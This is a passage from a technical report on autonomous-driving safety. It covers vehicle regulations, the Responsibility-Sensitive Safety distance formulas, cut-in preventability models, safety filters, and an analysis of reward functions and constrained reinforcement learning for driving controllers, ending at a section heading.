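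### Uptake in Europe, China and the United States

The EU has had its own rules for approving driverless vehicles since 2022. According to the European Union, these already require a safety management system, checks on simulation and reports from vehicles in use. No. 185 therefore changes less for manufacturers there than in a country with no such rules, although it offers them approval that other countries in the 1958 Agreement will recognise. In 2026, the EU added technical specifications for automated valet parking to its own rules.

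China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July, the same day as the UN's notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative had told UN colleagues that the country's regulation built on the draft Global Technical Regulation but added more detailed provisions. For example, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes as it comes to a stop, not just brake in its lane.

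The United States backed the UN texts, but a safety case does not meet its requirement that federal vehicle standards be objective and specific. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the Global Technical Regulation into federal law, though the text may still influence what US regulators expect of manufacturers. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework. Consumer Reports opposes weakening local control, and 52 per cent of adults in its survey wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how driverless vehicles may use local roads.

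NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments, by 31 July 2027, on a list of possible chapters that includes safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It plans to publish drafts one chapter at a time.

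## Safe-distance formulas as a definition of careful driving

Regulation No. 185 requires careful driving but leaves manufacturers to show what that means in metres and seconds. Engineers already have formulas for parts of careful driving, mostly for how far to stay behind another car and when to brake for one that cuts in. A computer can check these formulas many times a second, so developers can also use them to restrain, train or test a learned controller.

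### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a driving-technology company that became part of Intel. They assumed that society would accept driverless cars only if the cars caused a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers do. They based that figure on airbags and aviation, not on a survey, and it is stricter than the hundredfold cut that Liu, Yang and Xu classed as broadly acceptable. Demonstrating it on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and testers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted to replace that driving with a mathematical proof.

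RSS interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

1. don't hit the car in front
2. don't cut in recklessly
3. don't insist on right of way
4. take care where visibility is limited
5. avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule gives the following distance. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at speed u and suddenly brakes at B metres per second squared, the hardest braking that anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind is travelling at speed v and takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at a during that time, and then brakes at b, the least braking it guarantees. Then

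- the follower travels vρ + ½aρ² before it brakes, by which time its speed is v + aρ
- it travels another (v + aρ)²/2b before it stops
- the leader travels u²/2B before it stops.

The safe gap is the follower's distance minus the leader's, or zero if that is negative:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the formula assumes that the leader brakes harder than the follower. After the two speeds become equal, the leader is the slower car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the cars are not touching at that point, they did not collide earlier.

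In one example, two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s before it starts to brake. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 84.5 metres to stop. The leader stops in 39.1 metres, so the safe gap is about 58 metres. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s², the safe gap is only about 30 metres.

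When the gap becomes too short, the follower must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the leader works by induction. The follower starts with a safe gap, each response gets it to the next safe moment without a collision, and the argument repeats. With several cars nearby, the follower calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for following and braking.

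### Who chooses the assumptions

The proof holds for any parameter values, but it guarantees people's safety only if the real cars stay within those values. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in about 4 metres less, and a follower that brakes no harder than its guaranteed minimum will hit it.

A cautious developer could assume that the car ahead might brake even harder, but the longer gaps this requires reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at 25 m/s carries at most about 2,570 cars an hour at 30-metre gaps and 1,420 at 58-metre gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic flow is impossible if followers assume the car ahead can stop instantly. Other drivers can also move into long gaps, and the follower then has to drop back again. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable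 and Preventable* (2023) reports 297 cut-ins in 63 hours of driving, nearly five an hour.

Public expectations therefore enter the formula through the choice of parameters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as drawing a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and notes that the line depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameter values, which could differ for wet roads or for robots that react faster than people.

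The main standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, has so far done more to establish which assumptions developers must make than what values to use for them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published it in 2022. According to IEEE, it defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in safety-related models. Slides about the project, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), give as an example the hardest braking to expect from a car ahead. A companion document, IEEE (2024), offers ways to identify and validate values for a given situation. The companies that build the cars play a large part in this work. In June 2022, when an Intel employee stepped down as chair of the group, IEEE (2022) reported that the acting chair came from Waymo and the secretary from Uber.

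*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, requires a car at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car in front. With the parameters above, the RSS gap at that speed is about 30 metres if the following car brakes at 4 m/s² and 17 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². Above 60 km/h, each country's own minimum distances apply.

### When a cut-in counts as preventable

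Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It forbids a lane-keeping system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex offers two reference drivers as guidance on what is preventable. The first is a braking-only model, a type that Japanese experts proposed in 2020, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). For a car that cuts in, it has these values:

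| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The driver notices the other car once it drifts from the centre of its lane by | more than 0.375 m |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |
| The driver brakes only if a collision is less than this far away at current speeds | 2 s |

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s and another, in the next lane, at 15 m/s. The slower car begins to drift across when it is 22 metres ahead. The model driver starts braking 1.15 seconds after the drift passes 0.375 metres, by which time the gap has shrunk to 10.5 metres. Slowing to the other car's speed takes up another 9.5 metres, so the driver avoids it by about a metre and the collision counts as preventable. If the gap is 20 metres at the start, the model driver hits the other car at a relative speed of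 about 14 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable.

The manufacturer may still have to prevent it. The main text of the regulation has a separate formula, which applies from the moment the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane line. The system must avoid the collision if the time left at that moment, at current speeds, is more than

relative speed/12 + 0.35 seconds

which is equivalent to a driver who responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The intruding car must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Suppose the slower car is 1.8 metres wide, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and it moves sideways at 1 m/s. Its wheel is then 0.3 metres over the line about 0.78 seconds after it begins to drift noticeably, when 12.2 metres and 1.22 seconds remain. The threshold is 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid a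 crash that the model driver could not. The annex anticipates such cases, since it expects machines to prevent some collisions that people can't.

The model driver may also be less competent than real drivers. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested two models on 38 near-crashes from American recordings of everyday driving, in which a car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second, which uses graded levels of danger instead of fixed thresholds, generally braked much earlier than the real drivers had.

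The comparison slightly favors the human drivers, because the sample includes only cut-ins in which they avoided a crash. But only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes, so excluding them changed little. If an assessor relied on the first model alone, a system that crashed in the same three cases would count as no worse than a careful driver.

Earlier evidence also suggests that the first model is slow to brake. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) examined 326 cut-ins and found that most drivers started to brake when the other car reached the lane line. In the example above, the model driver starts to brake when the other car's wheel is almost 0.7 metres past the line. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) objected to a similar 30-centimetre threshold in draft EU rules because it leaves out common dangerous cut-ins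 that a system could recognise earlier.

### Filters, rewards and tests

A developer can apply a safe-distance rule to a learned controller while it drives, while it trains, or once it is finished.

While the car drives, a filter checks each action the controller proposes. The car carries out safe actions, and the filter replaces unsafe ones with a fallback such as braking, as train protection does on a metro. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), practical systems are likely to need a mechanism like this, because most published evidence for end-to-end driving consists of benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees.

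Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the car is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For following, h could be the actual gap minus the safe gap. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. With α at 0.5 per second, a car with 10 metres to spare may lose at most 5 metres of margin per second. With 2 metres to spare it may lose 1, and at the limit it may lose none. If the controller's choice breaks the condition, the filter usually picks the nearest action that satisfies it, so the car slows a little early on instead of braking hard at the last moment.

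A developer can instead put the rule in the reward, which falls whenever the controller breaks it. The controller may then learn to keep its distance, but nothing stops it from getting too close. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) compared the two methods in a simulation with 20 obstacles. With neither method, the learned controller collided in 19.4 per cent of runs. A barrier term in the reward reduced this to 15.6 per cent, a filter to 10.8 per cent and both together to 9.8 per cent. Some collisions still happened with the filter because avoiding one obstacle can conflict with avoiding another when braking and steering are limited. The filter also acts at intervals, while the mathematics assumes continuous control.

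The guarantee also depends on knowing how the vehicle will respond. Without a usable model of its motion, developers can train the filter itself by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that such a filter greatly reduced safety violations during training, but notes that the filter has no formal guarantee.

A controller trained without a safety filter may constantly propose dangerous actions and depend on a filter added later to catch them. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) took simulated controllers that had collided on unfamiliar roads and retrained them with a barrier filter switched on, subtracting points each time it intervened. After retraining, the filter changed 6.1 per cent of their actions, down from 13.7 per cent. Traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles a second,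 so the cars had not become safer just by stopping.

An evaluator can use the rule to test a controller without changing the controller itself. The evaluator can apply the formula to a recorded drive and count how often the gap was too short, or run thousands of simulated cut-ins and fail any controller that has a preventable crash.

### A filtered controller in simulated traffic

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, used a safe-distance formula both to filter the controller's choices and to set its reward. Under their formula, as under RSS, a gap is safe if the follower could still stop in time when the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. At each step the controller could speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane, and the filter ruled out any choice that the formula classed as unsafe. The reward was the car's speed as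 a fraction of its target speed while its gaps were safe, and zero otherwise.

The full system had up to 11 neural networks. Most were trained with some actions unavailable, so that if the filter rejected one network's choice, another could provide an alternative. The researchers compared the system with several other controllers in the CARLA simulator. In the adversarial scenarios, neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the controlled car's lane. The table gives the percentage of trips without a collision.

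| Scenario | Plain reinforcement learning | Trained with a limit on average cost | Safe-distance filter | Filter with lane mappings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0 | 48.7 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 95.4 |
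| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 85.8 | 92.7 |

In ordinary traffic, the filter alone almost eliminated collisions. But the plain controller is a weak comparison. It crashed on 91 per cent of two-lane trips and 3 per cent of merges, so it was probably trained badly.

In the adversarial tests, much depended on which cars the formula was applied to. In two-lane traffic, the basic filter avoided a collision on only 38 per cent of trips. Adding what Yan and colleagues call mappings raised that to 87.5 per cent. One mapping requires safe gaps in both lanes when a car is near the line between them. The mappings also changed the set of actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking both lanes.

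The full system still crashed on about 5 to 7 per cent of adversarial trips, and on 13.4 per cent in a separate test with more lanes. When the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the car can't change lane, no action is safe under the formula, and the filter makes the car hold its speed.

The conditions were also easy in some respects. Although the paper is about highway driving, the car's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h). The simulator gave the car the exact position and speed of every other vehicle. Each trip lasted at most 40 seconds, so 1,000 trips without a collision would total only about 11 hours of driving.

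### Errors, blind spots and blame

On a real road, the car has to estimate the values that go into the formula. In the first example, if its sensors overestimate the leader's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated gap is about 3 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each made a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could check each system separately with about 100,000 hours of recordings. But heavy rain can affect cameras and laser sensors at the same time, and then their errors are related. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later work that extends RSS to allow for uncertain perception, along with extensions for swerving and for reducing risk earlier.

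A following-distance formula also covers only the cars that the sensors can see. The fourth RSS rule deals with hidden road users, but to turn it into a speed limit, a developer has to assume how fast they might appear. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian 2 metres from the car's path. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the path in 1.3 seconds. A child running at 4 m/s reaches it in half a second, before the car in the first example has begun to brake. A developer who assumes there is a running child behind every parked van will build a very slow car, but if the developer allows only for walking adults, the car will sometimes hit a child.

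Another objection is that RSS assigns blame without necessarily reducing harm. Its proof shows that a car that follows the rules won't cause a crash, and that nobody would crash if everyone followed them. Because real drivers don't always follow them, a car could be in many crashes without being to blame for any. For example, a careful driver who sees a car coming up fast behind might speed up a little to make room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left this out of their definition of a proper response because it could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front, and resolving the conflict would mean considering all the vehicles together.

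They can reply that the fifth rule requires a car to avoid any crash it safely can, whoever is to blame. Regulation No. 157 has almost the same requirement. *CARGO* (2026), a training method for cooperating vehicles, goes further by redefining responsibility as how much of the risk a vehicle could have avoided by choosing a safer action close to its usual behaviour. By that measure, a car that could easily have made room shares responsibility for a crash, even if the driver behind was following too closely.

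Rules against collisions can also make a car drive too cautiously. In Yan and colleagues' exit scenario without adversaries, the basic filter avoided collisions on 99.7 per cent of trips, but the car took its exit on only 42.3 per cent. With the full system, it took the exit on 80.2 per cent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car that blocks traffic is of little use, and made usefulness one of the goals of RSS. Its formula can allow shorter gaps than many drivers leave, if the car responds quickly and brakes well. At 25 m/s, a car covers the 30-metre gap in only 1.2 seconds.

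A pass/fail test for collisions won't detect excessive caution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware in 108 cut-ins. It passed with no collisions, but the assessors rated 98 of the runs "ultra-conservative". In the runs with the strongest over-braking, a deceleration of less than 1 m/s² would have been enough. Regulation No. 157 requires a system to restore its following distance after a cut-in without harsh braking, but gives no figure for "harsh".

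## Reward functions for learned driving, and what they trade for a crash

A safe-distance rule can keep a learned controller from driving too close to other cars, but it gives the controller no reason to go anywhere. In reinforcement learning that reason comes from the reward, which developers usually write as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × discomfort − w₃ × rule-breaking − w₄ × crash

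The weights in a reward function determine how much progress offsets a crash. If the controller earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 points for a crash, one crash cancels 100 metres of progress. Suppose that pulling out in front of a lorry gains 10 metres and carries a 5 per cent risk of a crash. The manoeuvre earns 10 points and loses an average of 5 to the crash penalty. A crash also ends the trip and forfeits the points still to come, so training favours the manoeuvre only if less than 100 metres of the trip remain.

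If a reward function gives one point per metre driven and subtracts 100 points for a crash, a car that crashes once every D metres earns D − 100 points between crashes. A parked car earns nothing, so driving scores higher than parking as long as crashes are more than 100 metres apart. If people crash about once every 800,000 km (8 × 10⁸ metres), the crash penalty would have to be about 8 × 10⁸ points for parking to score higher than driving less safely than people do. The 800,000 km is a round figure, and the actual distance depends on the country and on which crashes are counted.

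### An audit of published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how far real rewards were from that figure. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all published between 2017 and 2020, and examined ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. They looked for eight problems:

1. points for behaviour that is supposed to help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as for results
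2. a higher score for a trip that everyone would consider worse
3. a tolerance for crashes that people would not share
4. loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress
5. missing considerations, such as the passengers' comfort
6. considerations counted twice
7. weights tuned by trial and error
8. an incomplete published description.

The first four are faults, and the others are warning signs. For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards. The table gives the total points for each trip, ignoring discounting and assuming a route length where the original paper gave none.

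| Task | Crash penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | up to 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
| Town driving, with imitation learning (2018) | 50 or 100 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Car-racing game (2018) | none | 532,980 | 0 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Motorway (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 |
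| Town driving, with a motion planner (2020) | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 |
| Town driving, end to end (2020) | 1 | 599 | 25 |

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash the higher score. The racing game is a special case, since nobody expects road safety from it. In the first row, wrecking the car costs as much as 0.02 millimetres of lost progress, though leaving the lane on the way to the crash costs another 2 points. (For the crowd task, the paper's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which is also the figure that fits the published result.)

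For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes it would take to make driving no better than parking. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

points for parking = p × points for success + (1 − p) × points for a crash

In the crowd task, a successful trip scores −31.4, so p is 0.962, or about 25 successful trips per crash. Each trip is 40 metres long, so this is one crash per kilometre. For the intersection task, it is one crash every 110 metres. The researchers estimate that even drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US crash only about 1/2,000 as often as the stricter of these two reward functions allows.

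The break-even point is the highest crash rate at which the reward still favours driving, not the rate a trained controller ends up with. Both rewards deduct points for every crash, so more training should keep reducing crashes if the controller can avoid them without losing much progress. Measuring crashes by distance also makes the intersection task look worse, because the task consists entirely of the most dangerous 20 metres of a journey. Even so, one crash for every five successful crossings is a very low standard.

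The weights were so low partly because of how researchers chose them. Eight of the research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the controller drove acceptably in their own tests. This method can hide a weight that is too low. A controller may behave well because the test roads offered few chances to gain reward by taking risks, or because training stopped before it found them. A different algorithm or a longer training run could then reveal the problem.

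Thirteen of the 19 rewards also paid for behaviour that usually helps, a practice called reward shaping. It speeds up learning, because a beginner that never reaches its destination still gets some feedback. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A safe form of shaping exists. The developer gives each situation s a value Φ(s) and, when the car moves from s to s′, adds

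γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ at 1, these additions sum to the last value minus the first. If every trip ends at the same value, the additions cannot change which way of driving scores best. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping offered such a guarantee.

### The same test on a reward from 2026

*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) gives nearly all the constants of a reward for town driving in CARLA, so anyone can repeat the parking test. At the hardest stage of training, routes are 100 to 150 metres long, and a car that drives perfectly at 6.5 metres per second earns about 2.6 points every twentieth of a second. A crash deducts 60 points, which is what perfect driving earns in 1.2 seconds. On a 125-metre route, a car that crashes halfway finishes with about 440 points. A parked car facing along its route earns at most 130 before the simulator ends the trip because the car is stuck.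 Crashing halfway therefore again scores higher than staying parked, though a successful trip earns about 2,300 points.

The simulated town contains no other vehicles or pedestrians, so a car can only hit scenery, and the trained controller rarely did. It completed 99 per cent of its test trips in the town where it trained and 68 to 98 per cent in seven others. A low crash penalty can be good enough for that research task, but reusing the same reward where a car could hit people would be dangerous.

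### Why developers do not raise the penalty

A penalty of 8 × 10⁸ would produce extremely uneven data. Suppose a controller is as safe as human drivers and its trips are 1 km long. Out of 800,000 trips, all but one would earn 1,000 points and the other would lose about 800 million. Training adjusts the controller according to the average result, and estimating that average to within 10 per cent takes about 100 crashes, or 80 million km of driving. Smaller samples would make the controller look far too safe or far too dangerous, and training would swing between the two estimates. Saleem and Kim restrict the ordinary reward at each step to between −10 and 10 points to avoid destabilising training in this way.

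A large crash penalty can also stop a controller from learning to drive early in training. An untrained controller crashes constantly, so staying still gives it the highest reward. It learns to do that and never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a controller that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

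### A limit instead of a price

Training with a separate cost and a limit on its average is called constrained reinforcement learning. It looks for the controller that

maximises average reward, subject to average cost ≤ κ

where κ is the limit. A common way to solve the problem introduces a multiplier, λ, and alternates between two steps. The controller trains for a while on reward − λ × cost, and then the program compares the measured cost with the limit and updates

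λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − κ))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose that a crash costs 1, the limit is one crash in 1,000 trips and η is 10,000. If the controller crashes on five trips in 1,000, λ rises by 40. It keeps rising until the controller meets the limit and falls when there is room to spare. λ does the same job as the crash penalty in a weighted sum, but training finds its value.

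Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested five constrained methods in a simulator that replayed recorded traffic, with other vehicles that could react. The reward was 1 point per metre, minus penalties for pointing the wrong way or straying from the middle of the lane. Arriving earned 10 points, and a trip that ended any other way earned −5. A separate cost was set at 2 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 2 for leaving the road.

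They then trained a second network to estimate how many steps remained before the next crash or road departure, up to 60 steps ahead, and gave each controller that estimate along with its sensor readings. The table shows average cost and the share of trips completed, without and with the estimate, on 1,000 test scenes from each of two data sets.

| Method | Waymo data: cost | Waymo data: completed | nuPlan data: cost | nuPlan data: completed |
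|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
| Replay of the recorded drivers | 0.16 | 100% | 0.07 | 100% |

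Only P3O improved on both measures in both data sets. With TRPO-PID on the nuPlan data, the forecast helped the car complete more trips but doubled the cost. The forecast's benefit was clearest when the researchers added random noise to the distance readings. At low noise levels, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of CPO with the forecast stayed below 3.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast for safety-critical use, but its cost was still about ten times that of the recorded drivers on the Waymo data and 16 times on nuPlan. They also do not report the limit, κ, so readers cannot tell whether any of the controllers met it.

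### Taking the limit from a tolerable crash rate

In principle, public expectations could enter training directly through κ. A regulator could set a tolerable crash rate, and the developer could set κ to match. Neither British law nor the UN regulation specifies a rate, so the regulator would first have to choose one. If it chose one crash in 800,000 km, κ would be 2 × 0.13 ÷ 800,000, or about 0.0000003 per scene, because the Waymo scenes average 130 metres and a crash adds 2 to the cost. The lowest cost any controller achieved on those scenes was far higher, at 1.15.

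Better controllers would not solve the problem, because training would almost never include a crash at the permitted rate. Saleem and Kim's training run lasted 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of simulated driving, and covered at most 160 km. A car as safe as a human driver would crash once in about 5,000 such runs. The program would therefore have few crashes from which to set the multiplier, λ. Suppose the program updates λ every 100 km and the controller crashes ten times as often as the limit allows. In 799 updates out of 800, the program records no crashes and lowers λ, unless λ is already zero. In the other update, the measured rate is 8,000 times the limit. Delavari and colleagues list rewards that are too infrequent among the persistent problems of learned driving, and crashes are an extreme case.

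Simulators also get the crash rate wrong. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed the recorded drivers in the simulator, the average cost was 0.16 per scene, equivalent to a crash or road departure every 1.6 km. Real drivers crash or leave the road far less often, so most of these events were presumably artefacts, such as slightly overlapping vehicle outlines or a simulated car reacting differently from the real one. In this simulator, human drivers would exceed a legal limit based on their own real-world record by a factor of half a million. Gathering the data on real roads would avoid such errors, but Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, call letting a car learn from actual collisions unacceptable, and few people would disagree.

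Developers therefore have to use events more common than crashes, such as near misses. If one near miss in 10,000 ends in a crash, a limit of one crash in 800,000 km becomes one near miss every 80 km, which a simulator can measure in an afternoon. The weakness of this method is that the ratio comes from human drivers, and a controller trained to avoid near misses may change it. For example, a near miss might be defined as being less than 1.5 seconds from a collision with a vehicle the sensors can see. A controller could learn to keep every visible car two seconds away and still drive too fast past parked vans, where the danger is a child it can't see. It would then have fewer near misses but no fewer crashes. A developer would have to keep checking the ratio against the fleet's real crashes, which again takes a great deal of driving.

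### Ranked rules and conditional rewards

Some methods avoid exchange rates by ranking. A rulebook lists the rules of driving in order of importance and scores how badly a trip breaks each one. If vᵢ(x) is the score of trip x on rule i, x is better than y when

vᵢ(x) < vᵢ(y) at the first rule where their scores differ

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane. The car can wait behind it for three minutes or cross a solid white line into an empty oncoming lane. It waits if the rule on white lines ranks above the rule on delay, and crosses if the order is reversed. In the British workshops, rural drivers and rural non-drivers disagreed about almost exactly this choice. They could argue about which rule should come first, but few would have had a view on how many points to deduct for crossing a white line.

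If a rulebook ranks collision risk first and counts every difference in risk, the car never leaves the depot. Passing a van carries slightly more collision risk than waiting behind it, and staying in the depot carries the least. The developer therefore has to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, perhaps one in ten million per manoeuvre, so a rulebook, like a reward function, needs a tolerable crash risk.

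Another approach is to reward progress only while the safety conditions hold. Yan and colleagues' highway controller, for example, earned points for speed only when its gaps were safe. Huang and colleagues multiply four scores between 0 and 1, for speed, position in the lane, direction and steadiness. If three scores are 0.9 and the fourth is 0, the average is 0.68 but the product is 0, so a high speed score cannot make up for driving out of the lane. The driving benchmark NAVSIM also multiplies its safety terms.

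Multiplying scores works as a veto only if the product covers the whole reward. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes its reward as having a "strict safety veto" because one failed condition reduces a product of four scores to zero. But the formula adds that product to three other terms, which a car still receives when it fails a condition. The system avoided nearly all collisions in simulation, but the veto can't be the only reason.

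Even a complete veto can only lower the score to zero, so a car that drives well for a kilometre and then hits someone keeps everything it earned before the crash and loses only what it would have earned afterwards. Huang and colleagues add a separate crash penalty for this reason. When they tested their method without it, the controller still had few collisions and hit vulnerable road users less often than any rival method in the comparison. They attribute this to the reward already falling when the car is in danger, before any crash. During training, a model that processes both images and text rates how risky the scene looks, and the target speed falls as the risk rises, so a car that speeds towards a pedestrian loses points even if it misses.

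### Comfort, courtesy and the law

Crashes have an obvious definition, but Knox and colleagues had difficulty defining three other parts of a driving reward. The natural measure of progress is the fraction of the route covered. It gives the same score to a taxi that always abandons its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though the researchers would much rather use the second.

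Reward functions usually represent comfort as a penalty for sharp braking or jerky steering. This penalty misses the fright of a passenger who sees a queue ahead and wonders whether the car has noticed it, even if the car then brakes gently and in good time. Ratings after each trip might capture that fright. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether people book the service again could be better evidence, though it comes far too late for the controller to identify which moment was at fault.

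A reward function that leaves out people outside the car does not penalise discourtesy towards them. If it counts only the car's own braking, for example, the car loses no points for merging in front of a lorry and making it brake hard. A developer can subtract points for the braking that the car forces on others, but then has to decide how much of a stranger's delay should count as much as one second of the passenger's time.

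Legal penalties don't give developers a ready-made weight for breaking the law, because fines, time in court and sometimes prison can't be converted into one another, let alone into metres. The weight a developer picks may also be too small to matter. Saleem and Kim's controller lost 8 points for running a red light, about what it earned in a sixth of a second of good driving, although it also earned points for stopping correctly. After training, it ran 347 of the 986 red lights it encountered. A much larger penalty would have had little effect, because the restriction that keeps training stable also limits the loss in any single step to 10 points.

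Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in the reward function in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, which it valued at $11.6 million each in 2020. Using money makes the trade-offs explicit, but it doesn't guarantee a standard that the public would accept. If each kilometre of travel is worth $1 to a passenger, driving breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. Suppose that human drivers kill someone about once in 100 million km. A fleet more than eight times as deadly would still earn a positive total reward, before counting injuries and damage.

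### Learning the reward from people's choices

Developers can also ask people to compare trips and work out the reward from their answers. Raters watch two clips, A and B, and say which drive they prefer. The program then looks for a reward under which

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the total reward of a clip. If 90 per cent of raters choose A, its total should be about 2.2 points higher. This suits comfort and courtesy, since people can often tell a considerate merge from a rude one without being able to define either. Knox and colleagues object that nobody can properly check a learned reward without already knowing the right answer, but their tests apply to it as well, and a learned reward that favours the crash over the parked car is plainly wrong.

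The method is much worse at measuring how bad a crash is. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer a trip that gets 10 metres further, which makes a metre worth about 0.04 points. Then suppose that all 1,000 raters prefer a trip without a crash to a trip with one. Researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the crash makes a trip at least 5.8 points worse, equivalent to losing about 140 metres of progress. But the answers would be just as consistent with a loss of 8 × 10⁸ metres, because agreement cannot exceed 100 per cent. To narrow the range, researchers would have to ask about gambles, such as whether arriving a minute sooner is worth an extra one-in-ten-million chance of a crash. Raters would find such numbers as hard to judge as the ones in the surveys of acceptable risk.

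## The NAVSIM driving score, from test to training target

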